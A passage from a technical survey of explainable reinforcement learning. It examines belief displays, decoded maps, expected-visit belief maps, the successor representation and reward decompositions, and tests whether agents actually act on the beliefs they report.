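On the 12-by-12 grid with five agents and no obstacles, BEPAL needed 18.23 steps and BAMS needed 21.64. On a 20-by-20 grid with five agents, BEPAL needed 43.77 and BAMS needed 53.79. The comparison with TarMAC is less trustworthy. Huang and colleagues report 34.59 steps for TarMAC on the small grid, while the BAMS paper reports 22.59 for what appears to be the same game. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have removed the leak in TarMAC's gates, but this is a guess.

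The ablations are more informative because they compare versions of one system. Huang and colleagues ran them on the small grid with ten obstacles and in a football simulator, where three attackers with limited vision try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

| Version | Predator-prey, steps | Football, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEPAL | 22.21 | 83.64% |
| Without reward prediction | 24.52 | 72.97% |
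| Without motion prediction | 36.86 | 19.14% |
| Without either | 39.37 | 8.35% |

Motion prediction accounts for most of the gain in both games. Yet across the two games, performance correlated more strongly with how accurately the agent predicted reward (0.55) than with how accurately it predicted motion (0.41). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which already predicts the agent's own reward. When the critic is good, both the policy and the reward predictions tend to be good, even though the reward head contributes little to performance. A policy that plays well can therefore also report accurately, without the reporting having caused the good play.

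In the game that Huang and colleagues illustrate, the predictions look sensible. At step 11, before the prey was found, agent 3 predicted that it was in an unexplored area. Arrows show how agent 3 expected its teammates to move, and Huang and colleagues read an arrow's length as certainty. By step 20, agent 3 had received no new messages for some time, and the arrows had become short. They lengthened again at step 21, when news of the prey arrived and all the agents headed for it.

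This reading is ambiguous because the best single prediction under squared error is an average. If a teammate is equally likely to go left or right, the average arrow has no length, and a viewer cannot distinguish it from a confident prediction that the teammate will stand still. If the prey is equally likely to be in either of two opposite corners, the best coordinates lie in the middle of the grid, where the prey cannot be. The older BAMS map can show both corners as half-bright, so the change that removed the agents' dependence on the grid also made the display worse at showing uncertainty.

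The auxiliary heads made each round of training take about 8 per cent longer, and the agents learned more slowly at first. The agents no longer need the decoder after training, so it takes a separate test to find out whether an action depends on the prediction.

### STRAT: a description in words

A map or an arrow takes some practice to read. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent called STRAT to fill in a short text about its situation at every step. Its five lines cover the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it brought progress, and the object the agent is carrying. The text has 90 tokens (words or numbers), of which 66 belong to a fixed template and 24 vary. The head predicts every token from the hidden state, and the loss is the average cross-entropy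 over the $L=90$ positions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ST}}=\mathbb E_t\Big[\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}-\log p_\theta(y_{t,\ell}\mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $y_{t,\ell}$ is the correct token at position $\ell$. The loss is small when the head gives the correct tokens a high probability. The template tokens soon become trivial to predict, so nearly all the later learning signal comes from the other 24 tokens.

The 60 tasks take place on a nine-by-nine grid, where the agent sees a five-by-five window. It may have to bring objects together to make new ones, but nobody tells it the goal or the rules, and it receives a reward only if it succeeds. The tasks form four families of 15. Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an otherwise identical agent trained by PPO alone, using ten training runs for each:

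- **Goal object already on the grid:** both agents solved the tasks.
- **Agent must make an object, then reach or hold it:** STRAT did better on all 15.
- **Agent must make an object, then put it beside another:** STRAT did better on 40 per cent, and neither agent solved the rest.
- **Agent must also line objects up along the way:** neither agent solved the tasks.

The researchers removed lines from the description to find out which ones mattered. On one task from the second family, the version that predicted only the goal and subgoal had a mean return of around 0.1, far below full STRAT. Removing the position also hurt performance. The version with only position and last action did well, as did the version without the action line. On another task from the same family, these two versions had a higher mean return than the full description. Position seems to be important, but the results do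 not support the researchers' conclusion that all the lines are needed.

They also present the text as a free, step-by-step display of the agent's beliefs. Some lines are beliefs only in a loose sense. The agent receives its direction as an input, so filling that slot doesn't require memory. If each agent trained on a single task, as the separate learning curves suggest, the goal was the same in every episode, and the head could memorize that line.

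The progress slot is more likely to mislead. A reader would take "closer" to be about distance, but Nasir and colleagues label it from the critic's estimates of future reward. The label depends on the change

$$\Delta V_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

A rise in the critic's estimate above a small threshold becomes "closer", a fall of more than the same amount becomes "farther", and anything in between becomes "same". The threshold was 0.00001, so almost any fluctuation in the estimate would count as movement. The labels for this slot come from the network's own critic rather than from ground truth, so an agent with a bad critic could learn to print "closer" while walking away from its target. Training with labels based on real distances worked about as well and sometimes better, and would give the word its ordinary meaning.

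Nasir and colleagues trained separate probes on the hidden state to check what it contained. The probes could extract whether the target was visible, and which stage of the task the agent had reached, much more easily from STRAT than from the PPO agent. This shows that the description shaped the memory. Nasir and colleagues do not report how often the printed descriptions were correct.

### Decoders that leave the agent alone

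BAMS, BEPAL and STRAT all let errors in the display change the memory, so it is hard to know whether the agent would have kept the displayed information otherwise. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a 2025 analysis of agents in an open-ended survival game, found that the hidden state revealed the agent's position only because the designers had trained it to predict position. When they removed that auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance.

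*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports that training an agent to predict the true state added almost nothing on simple tasks, because the agent had already learned the state from reward. It helped more where ordinary training failed. An auxiliary loss also does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs will be easy to read from its memory. In *SkyNet* (2026), which studies a game with hidden cards, a linear probe on the best version of the memory explained about 8 per cent of the variation in the total of the agent's own hidden cards and 17 per cent for the opponent's.

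The alternative is to block the gradient between the decoder and the memory. The decoder still learns from its errors, but those errors do not train the memory. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues did this in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019), using a network that learned to predict future first-person views. In a simulated city, a separate decoder turned the network's memory into a map seen from above. Each building appeared on the map once the camera had seen it and stayed there after it went out of view, although nobody had trained the memory on maps. The maps improved when the network had to predict further ahead, because the next frame usually resembles the last few and can be predicted with little knowledge of the city.

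In the city, a hand-written program moved the camera, so the memory did not have to serve a policy that was still learning. When Gregor and colleagues trained the memory together with an agent in other environments, the map error varied widely. They suggest that the rewards may have disturbed the memory, or that its encoding of the layout kept changing too quickly for the decoder to learn. A poor map from an agent left unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from its memory. One of their memories stored every past vector but gave worse maps than a more compact one, probably because the decoder could not extract the stored information.

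An accurate map can also be misleading, because the decoder can memorise object positions in its own weights. In one of the rooms that Guo and colleagues tested, the objects were always in the same places. Every method they tried gave accurate object positions there, and they suspect that the decoder had memorised them. In two environments where the positions changed with each episode, the decoder could recover almost nothing about them. Experimenters should move the objects between episodes before they conclude that a map reflects the agent's beliefs.

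In a further test, Guo and colleagues placed two objects in a small room, trained networks to predict future observations, and used such a decoder to map what the networks remembered. When the objects had no effect on the agent, they disappeared from the map as soon as the agent turned away. When touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, the map kept track of both. If the agent had seen only one, the map spread the other's possible location over the places the agent had not yet checked. If the decoder had changed the memory, the map might well have kept the harmless objects too, and a viewer could not have told that the network did not need to remember them.

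### What a readable report costs

Every design so far needs ground truth to train its decoder. BAMS and BEPAL rely on a central controller that tracks all the agents. STRAT uses the simulator's full state, the hidden rules of each task and a precomputed plan for solving it. This information is readily available in a game, but for a robot in a real building, somebody would have to build an accurate simulator or label recordings. Blocking the decoder's gradient from reaching the agent lets the agent learn without ground truth, but the decoder still needs it.

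A person also decides in advance what the display can contain. The BAMS map has no entry for how old information is, so a sighting from the last step and one from twenty steps ago may look the same. STRAT must name a goal even at the first step, when the agent may have no evidence about it. The head computes a probability for each possible word, but a printed sentence shows only the chosen word. If an agent turns north for a reason that has no slot, the display will omit that reason, though the facts it lists may all be true.

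Nishimori and colleagues avoid both drawbacks on small problems. Their agent has a few discrete internal states and learns from reward alone when to switch between them. Its action depends directly on its current internal state and observation. After training, they draw a graph of how the agent moves between pairs of observations and internal states. In the Tiger problem, the graph showed that the agent opens a door after hearing the tiger behind the other one at least twice in a row. This rule makes sense because, with their rewards of 0.1 for the right door and −1 for the tiger, opening a door after one sound loses 0.065 on average, while opening it after two gains about 0.067. In a second problem, the graph showed that the agent paused needlessly at the start of one route.

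Nobody had to label these states, but a person has to work out what each one means. That is manageable with the ten internal states of the Tiger problem, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes difficult with large or continuous ones. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps a continuous memory and gives the policy two summaries of it, an estimate and its uncertainty. The designers call these summaries a belief, but without a decoder a viewer would not know which object or place the numbers refer to.

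## How can a policy report what it expects to happen?

A map of the agent's surroundings can show where the target probably is, but not what the agent expects to gain by going north instead of south. An agent that learns Q-values compresses this information into a single number for each action. If the grid agent gives "east" a Q-value of 0.81, it may expect a guaranteed reward on the third move or a 90 per cent chance of a reward on the second.

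In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield proposed keeping the information that a Q-value leaves out. While their agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a table of the states it expects to pass through after each action. They call this table a *belief map*, written $H$, and say it shows the agent's intended outcome.

### A second table

For each state $s$ and action $a$, $H(s,a)$ has an entry for every pair of state and action in the environment. The entry is the number of times the agent expects to be in that state and take that action, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$ just as later rewards are. The agent learns $Q$ by ordinary Q-learning and, after every move, updates $H$ in the same way:

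$$H(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow H(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(1_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma\,H(s_{t+1},m)-H(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and $1_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The update for $H$ adds the visit just made, where Q-learning adds the reward just received. The agent would learn the same Q-values without $H$.

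The method needs a lot of memory because every Q-value needs its own table. The researchers' version of Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, has 162 states and two actions, so the agent has 324 Q-values but about 105,000 entries in $H$. In Taxi, a small driving game with 500 states and six actions, a full set of tables would need nine million entries.

### Two states in a chain

Suppose state A always leads to state B, where the episode ends. There is only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in B and nothing in A. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and both tables start at zero. On each pass the agent updates A and then B:

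| Pass | Expected visits to A, from A | Expected visits to B, from A | Q-value of A | Q-value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the second pass, the entry for A moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75. The entry for B moves halfway from 0 to 0.45, reaching 0.225. The 0.45 is the discount times the 0.5 visits to B that the agent had recorded for B itself.

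These entries are not probabilities. A leads to B with certainty, but the entry for B never rises above 0.9, because the visit comes one step later. In the limit, the two entries add up to 1.9, and in an environment that never ends, a row would add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) multiplies a table of this kind by $1-\gamma$ so that each row sums to one. Each row is then a probability distribution over states at a randomly chosen future time, not the chance that the agent ever gets to a given state. An entry that was 0.81 before rescaling can still mean either a certain visit in two steps or a 90 per cent chance of a visit in one.

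$H$ is also not a forecast that anyone has checked against the world. After the second pass, the agent has gone from A to B every time, but the entry for B is only a quarter of its final value because $H$ starts at zero and is updated gradually. The decoded maps in BAMS are trained on the true positions of things, whereas $H$ is trained on one observed step and its own earlier estimates.

The Q-value of A is also 0.225 at this point, for the same reasons, so the map accurately reflects an estimate that is wrong. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know why an agent undervalues a good action.

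### Why the map matches the Q-values

Yau and colleagues call $H$ *consistent* with $Q$ if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a)[s',a']\,R(s',a')=Q(s,a).$$

$R$ is a map of the reward for each state and action. For A after two passes, the sum is $0.75\times0+0.225\times1=0.225$.

They prove by induction that this holds after every update. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose it holds before an update. Write $H\cdot R$ for the sum above, and apply it to the updated map:

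$$\begin{aligned}H_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)\cdot R&=(1-\alpha)\,H(s_t,a_t)\cdot R+\alpha\big(1_{s_t,a_t}\cdot R+\gamma\,H(s_{t+1},m)\cdot R\big)\\&=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},m)\big)\\&=Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t).\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces each $H\cdot R$ with the corresponding Q-value, which the induction allows, and the last line is the Q-learning update. (One line of the published proof leaves out $\gamma$, apparently by mistake.) The argument relies on three assumptions:

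- **Tables:** each update must change only the entry for the current state and action. An update to a neural network also shifts its output for other states.
- **A start from zero:** if $H$ starts from random numbers, the two sides generally disagree at first and only converge with training.
- **Fixed rewards:** the reward must depend only on the state and action, so that $1_{s_t,a_t}\cdot R$ equals the reward the agent actually received.

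The proof does not assume that the agent has learned well. It also allows random transitions, because both updates use the same observed next state. Yau and colleagues prove the same result for Monte Carlo learning, which updates from the full return at the end of each episode, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and therefore two sets of maps.

However, the condition puts no limit on entries for unrewarded states. In the chain, the entry for A is multiplied by a reward of zero, so a map with 1,000 visits to A and 0.225 to B would also be consistent. In the standard version of Cartpole, every step earns the same reward, so the condition constrains only the total number of visits and not where they fall. The update rule makes the entries counts of expected visits. The researchers confirmed numerically that $H\cdot R$ reproduces the Q-values of their tabular agents, which is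 a good check on the code but cannot verify every part of a map.

### Can someone recover the map after training?

Yau and colleagues also present a theorem that nobody can produce this kind of explanation post hoc if an environment has more than one optimal policy, because different futures can have the same value.

In their example, the starting state has two moves, up and down, which lead to different states. On the second move, repeating the first direction earns 2 and switching earns 1. There is no discount, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take.

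This is true only for observers who see very little. An observer with the whole Q-table and the rules of the game can follow each first move to its end and see that up leads to up and down leads to down. The observer still doesn't know how the agent will break the tie at the start, but $H$ would not settle that either, since it contains one map for each move. As the researchers note, the example does rule out training a model to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

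The two-state chain gives a stronger reason for recording $H$ during training. Suppose the agent had started with an extra episode that ended after the step from A to B. Two full passes later, its Q-values would still be 0.225 and 0.75, but its map for A would contain 0.875 visits to A instead of 0.75. The two agents have the same Q-table, policy and environment, so nobody could later use these to tell which map belongs to which agent. The difference disappears as learning converges, because the map then depends only on the policy and the environment.

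Running the policy shows what will happen, which can differ from what the agent expects. In the chain, the agent goes from A to B every time, but observing this doesn't explain why it values A at only 0.225. Even a fully trained agent's expectations can differ from what happens if its training environment was different from the one it now acts in, or if it learned from an unrepresentative store of past experience.

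Many users care more about what will happen, and post hoc methods can answer that in detail. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) explains a policy that chooses the quality of each few seconds of streamed video. The policy's reward has one term for picture quality and penalties for changes in quality and for stalling. CrystalBox runs the finished policy on recorded network conditions, records how much each term contributes to the discounted return, and trains a separate network to predict these contributions.

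In one comparison, the policy chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, even though recent network conditions had been very similar. LIME, which fits a linear model to the policy's output, highlighted much the same inputs for both. The predicted returns were more informative because they included an expected stalling penalty for high quality in the first situation but not in the second.

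The method leaves the policy unchanged, but it needs a simulator and recorded conditions. It also estimates the reward the policy will actually receive rather than the reward it expects. If the policy had chosen medium quality because of a mistaken estimate of stalling, the display would show the correct estimate instead of the mistaken one.

### Three small games

Yau and colleagues tested their maps on Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi. Their Blackjack agent trained for 500,000 hands and can only hit (take a card) or stick. The result of sticking depends on the dealer's hand, which violates the assumption of fixed rewards, so they added four end states: bust, won, drew and lost.

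With a hand of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map for hitting peaks at the current hand, which is part of every possible future, and at a hand of 20, because four of the thirteen card values count as ten. The map also shows that the agent expects to keep hitting until its total is high enough. Because this game has no discount and no hand can recur, the entries approximate probabilities. They still depend on recent luck, since with a learning rate of 0.1, the last ten times the agent hit in a given state account for about 65 per cent of the map for that choice.

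The most useful result comes from a second Blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, that played too cautiously. With a hand of 7 against the dealer's 5, its map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the well-trained agent's map did. This difference explains the caution because the consistency proof shows that each extra expected bust lowers the Q-value of hitting by a known amount. Simulating future hands would not have revealed the problem, because a simulation draws cards from the true deck.

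In Cartpole, the map differed from simulation for another reason. The game is deterministic, so rerunning it from the same position always gives the same path. But the agent sees only which of 162 coarse bins the position falls into, so its map spreads over the many paths that have started from that bin. Yau and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty about the future, which seems right.

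The Taxi agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in an episode, its map shows the outward and return routes on top of each other, and by the end only the shortest path to the destination remains. Saulières classifies the method as explanation by sequence, but the map does not show the order of events, so a viewer who did not know the task could not tell which route came first.

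The paper and Saulières's survey both describe the strength of a cell's colour as the agent's confidence that it will go there. That interpretation depends on the discount, which is 1 in the paper's main text and 0.9 in its supplement. With a discount of 0.9, a cell that the taxi is certain to reach in ten steps has an entry of only 0.35.

### Comparing two actions

Two maps can show why an agent prefers one action to another. Yau and colleagues subtract the map for the second-best action, $a^1$, from the map for the best, $a^0$:

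$$G=H(s,a^0)-H(s,a^1).$$

The consistency condition means that multiplying $G$ by the rewards gives the exact difference between the two Q-values. In one Taxi state, the best and second-best moves led to separate, equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in the theorem. In another, the second-best move would have left the taxi where it was. The researchers rescale the maps to run from 0 to 1 for display, so the displayed differences may no longer add up to the difference in Q-values.

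In two Cartpole examples in the supplement, the maps of two agents support opposite moves in the same numbered state. The map of an agent trained by Monte Carlo learning supports moving right, because moving left risks drifting towards the edge, while the map of an agent trained by Q-learning supports moving left, because moving right could lead to failure. Both explanations sound sensible, and both may be correct, since each map is based on its own agent taking all the later actions. The examples still show how easily a viewer can find a reason for either move. The researchers warn that an explanation of one agent may not apply to another, even a similarly trained one.

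### Expected and intended outcomes

The map shows what the agent expects, which is not always what it intends, though the paper uses both words for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. A belief map of his decision would show the payment and the wrecked car equally clearly, but he intends only the payment.

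Their informal test for whether an outcome was intended is to suppose that another action were guaranteed to bring it about. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The damage to the car was a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Colouring a map by reward would not separate intended outcomes from unintended ones. A robot that fetches coffee may earn no reward for getting the beans, but it gets them on purpose, as a step towards the coffee. Getting the beans counts as intended because the robot would skip that step if they were already there.

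Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, judge intention from the finished policy and a model of the environment. They ask how close the policy comes to making an event, such as a collision, as likely as possible:

$$\rho=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}.$$

$P_\pi$ is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. If $P_{\min}$ is 0.1, $P_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $P_\pi$ is 0.8, then $\rho$ is 0.875. Under this method, a high $\rho$ counts as evidence of intention only if the gap between $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ is also large, because otherwise the agent had little influence over the event. An investigator could use the method after an accident without any record of the agent's training.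 It shows whether the agent acted as if it were aiming for the event, but not what its Q-values were based on.

### When networks replace the tables

For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a neural network to output $H$, by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the update:

$$\mathcal L_H=\mathbb E\,\big\|1_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma\,H(s_{t+1},m)-H(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2.$$

The proof no longer applies. The researchers attribute this to the random starting weights, which break the first step of the induction. The second step fails too, because a network cannot change its output for one state without affecting its output for others.

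Their design also weakens the link between the map and the Q-value because the two come from separate networks with separate weights. In Cartpole, one network receives four numbers and the other receives a list of 162 entries with the current bin marked. The map network gets nothing from the Q-network except the choice of the next action, so it learns where the policy tends to go, not how the Q-network arrived at its estimate. If the Q-network overvalues a dead end because it looks like a rewarding place, the map could correctly show the agent getting stuck there and give no hint of the mistake.

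Comparing $H\cdot R$ with the network's Q-value would expose such a gap, but the researchers report this comparison only for tables. They show that the Taxi maps from networks look similar to those from tables, though the contrasts between actions are fuzzier. They also warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to blame the wrong party for an accident.

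### The successor representation

Expected visits have a longer history in reinforcement learning. In 1993, Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation*, a table of the discounted number of future visits to each state under a given policy. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) gives it for pairs of states and actions. If $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the table adds up the expected visits now, after one step, after two steps and so on:

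$$M^\pi=I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\cdots=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying this table by a list $w$ of the expected rewards gives the Q-values, $M^\pi w$. For the two-state chain,

$$M^\pi=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The belief map for A converges to the top row. A converged belief map is thus the successor representation of the agent's final policy, and anyone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can compute it afterwards. The product $M^\pi w$ also separates what the agent will do from the rewards it receives. If the reward for acting in A changed to 2 and the policy stayed the same, the new Q-value of A would be $1\times2+0.9\times1=2.9$, with no further learning.

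Yau and colleagues add the link to learning. Their map follows the agent's best action as it changes during training, and uses the same experience and learning rate as the Q-values. The map and the Q-values therefore agree before learning has converged, when an agent's mistakes most need explaining.

Researchers have extended the successor representation to larger problems, mainly to help agents learn. *Successor features* replace the count for each state with the discounted total of a limited number of features. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a network that learns these features by predicting the reward and reconstructing the state. This saves a lot of memory, but the learned features have no labels, so a person would learn little from a list of their expected totals. A *successor measure*, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*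 (2025) describes as the discounted probability of reaching some subset of states, could be easier to read if a person chose the subset.

Yau and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which the map counts visits to concepts that people understand. A chess program could then explain a move by reporting that it will lead to a pinned knight. They did not build this. Saulières describes a related 2023 method by Tsuchiya and colleagues, in which the user defines types of state and extra networks learn to estimate how much each type contributes to the Q-value.

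### Kinds of reward and points in time

A Q-value adds up rewards over future steps, over places and over kinds of reward. With $r_c$ for the reward of kind $c$, and $P_h(s',a')$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a'$ in state $s'$ after $h$ steps, this is

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_h\gamma^h\sum_{s',a'}P_h(s',a')\sum_c r_c(s',a').$$

A designer can choose which of these sums to keep as separate terms. The belief map keeps places separate and sums over time. *Reward decomposition* (Juozapaitis et al., 2019) keeps the kinds of reward separate. The agent learns one Q-value for each kind and compares two actions kind by kind. For example, driving fast might be worth 8 for speed and −3 for safety, and driving slowly 4 and 0. Driving fast then gains 4 on speed and loses 3 on safety. When there are many kinds of reward, a shorter explanation lists only the advantages needed to outweigh the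 disadvantages.

This display stays small even if the environment is huge, which is probably partly why it is popular. Of the ten works that Saulières lists as explaining actions by expected reward, eight use it. But it works only if the reward has meaningful parts, and it doesn't show where or when the agent expects them. Yau and colleagues point out that one could split a Q-value by place and by kind of reward at the same time.

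The remaining option is to keep the time steps separate. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. Split by time step, they become:

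- **Up:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- **Down:** 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. The network predicts the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one total for all later steps. It learns each prediction from the next state's prediction for one step less. A network trained only to make the sum of its outputs match the Q-value did not learn the correct split. The consistency condition has the same weakness, because a correct total does not guarantee correct parts.

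Towers and colleagues applied the method to Atari games, which are far larger than anything Yau and colleagues tried. They took trained DQN agents and retrained them to predict separate rewards. In one run, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The new agents processed about 10 per cent fewer steps per second. Their Q-values were close to those of the originals, but the display still explains the retrained agent rather than the original.

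In a frame from Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The peaks in its forecast at 6 and 15 steps were sharp, while the later ones spread over several steps. In Seaquest, the agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired right away than if it waited, and the two forecasts were the same after that. A pair of Q-values would have shown only that firing was a little better. These are selected frames, and most of the evidence for the forecasts is that they match how people understand the games.

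Towers and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had shown that explanations by future state, including the belief map, could scale to complex environments. That still seems to be the case. Later work has mostly asked people to choose a few outcomes of interest instead of mapping every state. *Temporal policy decomposition*, which Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, introduced, predicts a chosen outcome $o$ for each future step under a given policy:

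$$O_h^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi\big].$$

If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of that event at step $h$, so distant events are not confused with unlikely ones. For the two-state chain, it would give a probability of 1 for being in B after one step, where the belief map shows 0.9. It can also describe what would follow actions the policy would not choose, so a user can compare this with what is expected to follow the chosen action. *TalkToAgent* (2025) likewise includes expected outcomes among the explanations users can request in ordinary language.

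Ruggeri and colleagues have to stop at some horizon of $H$ steps ($H$ is not a map here). If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, those beyond the horizon contribute at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude to the discounted total. With a discount of 0.9, a horizon of 40 steps leaves out at most 0.15. With a discount of 0.99, which Towers and colleagues used for Atari, the same horizon could leave out as much as 67. Reducing that to 0.15 would take about 650 steps. The method also treats the policy as a black box and learns the outcomes from scratch. Like CrystalBox, it estimates what will happen under the policy, which may differ from the expectation behind the agent's own Q-values.

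## Does the policy act on the beliefs it reports?

A policy can output an accurate map or forecast and still ignore it when choosing an action. Suppose the grid agent's hidden state has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The action head uses the first, and the belief head uses the second:

- the agent goes east if $h_1>0$ and west otherwise;
- the display reads "target is east" if $h_2>0$ and "target is west" otherwise.

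Training on the target's true position can make $h_2$ perfectly accurate. But if $h_1$ just alternates so that the agent sweeps the grid row by row, the report does not affect the action. The agent will still often go east while the display reads "target is east", and a viewer will naturally take the report as the reason for the move.

An experimenter can find this out by editing the hidden state. Flipping the sign of $h_2$ reverses only the report, and flipping the sign of $h_1$ reverses only the action.

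In a less obvious case, both numbers record which side the target is on. The agent acts on the target's position and the report gives it correctly, but the two heads use separate copies of the information. The display becomes misleading when the copies disagree, for instance because a new observation has updated only one of them.

### True, present and used

Someone who relies on a belief display may be assuming three things: that the report is true of the world, that the hidden state contains the information, and that the action depends on it. Each assumption needs its own test. An experimenter can use the simulator to check whether the report is true. To show that the hidden state contains the information, the experimenter has to show that a decoder that receives the hidden state does better on new cases than one that doesn't. To show that the policy uses the information, the experimenter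 has to change that information and see whether the action changes.

A report's accuracy doesn't show whether the policy acts on it. When the goal never changes, a decoder can memorise the answer and report it correctly whatever the agent believes. If the agent mistakes a shadow for the target and walks towards it, an engineer would want the display to show the target at the shadow, because the agent is acting on that false belief.

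Training on ground truth can make the reported beliefs differ from the ones the policy acts on. The maps in BAMS and most of the predictions in BEPAL and STRAT are trained to match the world, regardless of what the policy uses. If the hidden state contains both a mistaken guess about the target's location and some evidence against it, the loss rewards the decoder for ignoring the guess. The display would then show the target's correct location while the agent walked to the wrong one.

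These heads did improve the agents' scores, so they changed the shared memory in some useful way, but this could happen without the policy using the displayed facts. Nasir and colleagues found that the vector shared by STRAT's actor, critic and text head kept more independent dimensions during training than the same vector in the ordinary PPO agent, whose representation partly collapsed. A richer vector could help the actor even if the actor doesn't use the agent's reported position. Learning the task also increases the number of independent dimensions, so the richer vector may partly result from better play.

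STRAT's "closer" or "farther" label differs in that it comes from the critic's change in value, so an accurate head describes the network rather than the world. However, it describes the critic, and the actor chooses the moves.

The expected-outcome map $H$ is arithmetically related to the Q-values, but the agent never uses it to choose actions. Doubling every entry in $H$ after training would not change any action.

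### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* shows how much work it takes to go from decoding a map to showing that an agent uses it. The agents learned from reward alone to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, sensing only their own motion. After each run, a separate decoder used the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory to predict which places within 2.5 metres of its path were free to walk through. No gradient passed from the decoder to the agent.

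The predicted maps overlapped the true ones by 32.5 per cent on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). As a control, the researchers moved an untrained network with random weights along the same paths, and the maps decoded from its memory had an overlap of 12.5 per cent. The decoder also filled in some features that are likely in houses generally. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

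Training agents with a depth camera to navigate did not clearly make their maps easier to decode, even though such agents navigate almost perfectly. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on overlap than those from an untrained agent's (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). These figures are not comparable with those for the blind agents because the researchers used different buildings for this test. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* suggests that sighted agents may store something sparser, such as a network of connected places, and use the camera for the details.

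The researchers also transplanted a blind agent's final memory into a second blind agent and sent it on the same journey. Route efficiency, on a scale where 100 per cent is the shortest path and a failed journey scores zero, rose from 62.9 per cent for the first agent to 85.0 per cent for the second. The second agent cut out loops and crossed places the first had never visited. With an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, it scored about 13 points lower. The result is strong evidence that the memory contained useful spatial information, but little evidence about whether the first agent used that information, because the researchers had trained the second agent to use transplanted memories.

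Another experiment did change the first agent's behaviour, by rebuilding its memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved until it had about a thousand. The agent therefore uses information from long ago, although that information need not be a map. Limiting the memory also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, so a thousand steps is only a rough measure of how far back the information it uses goes.

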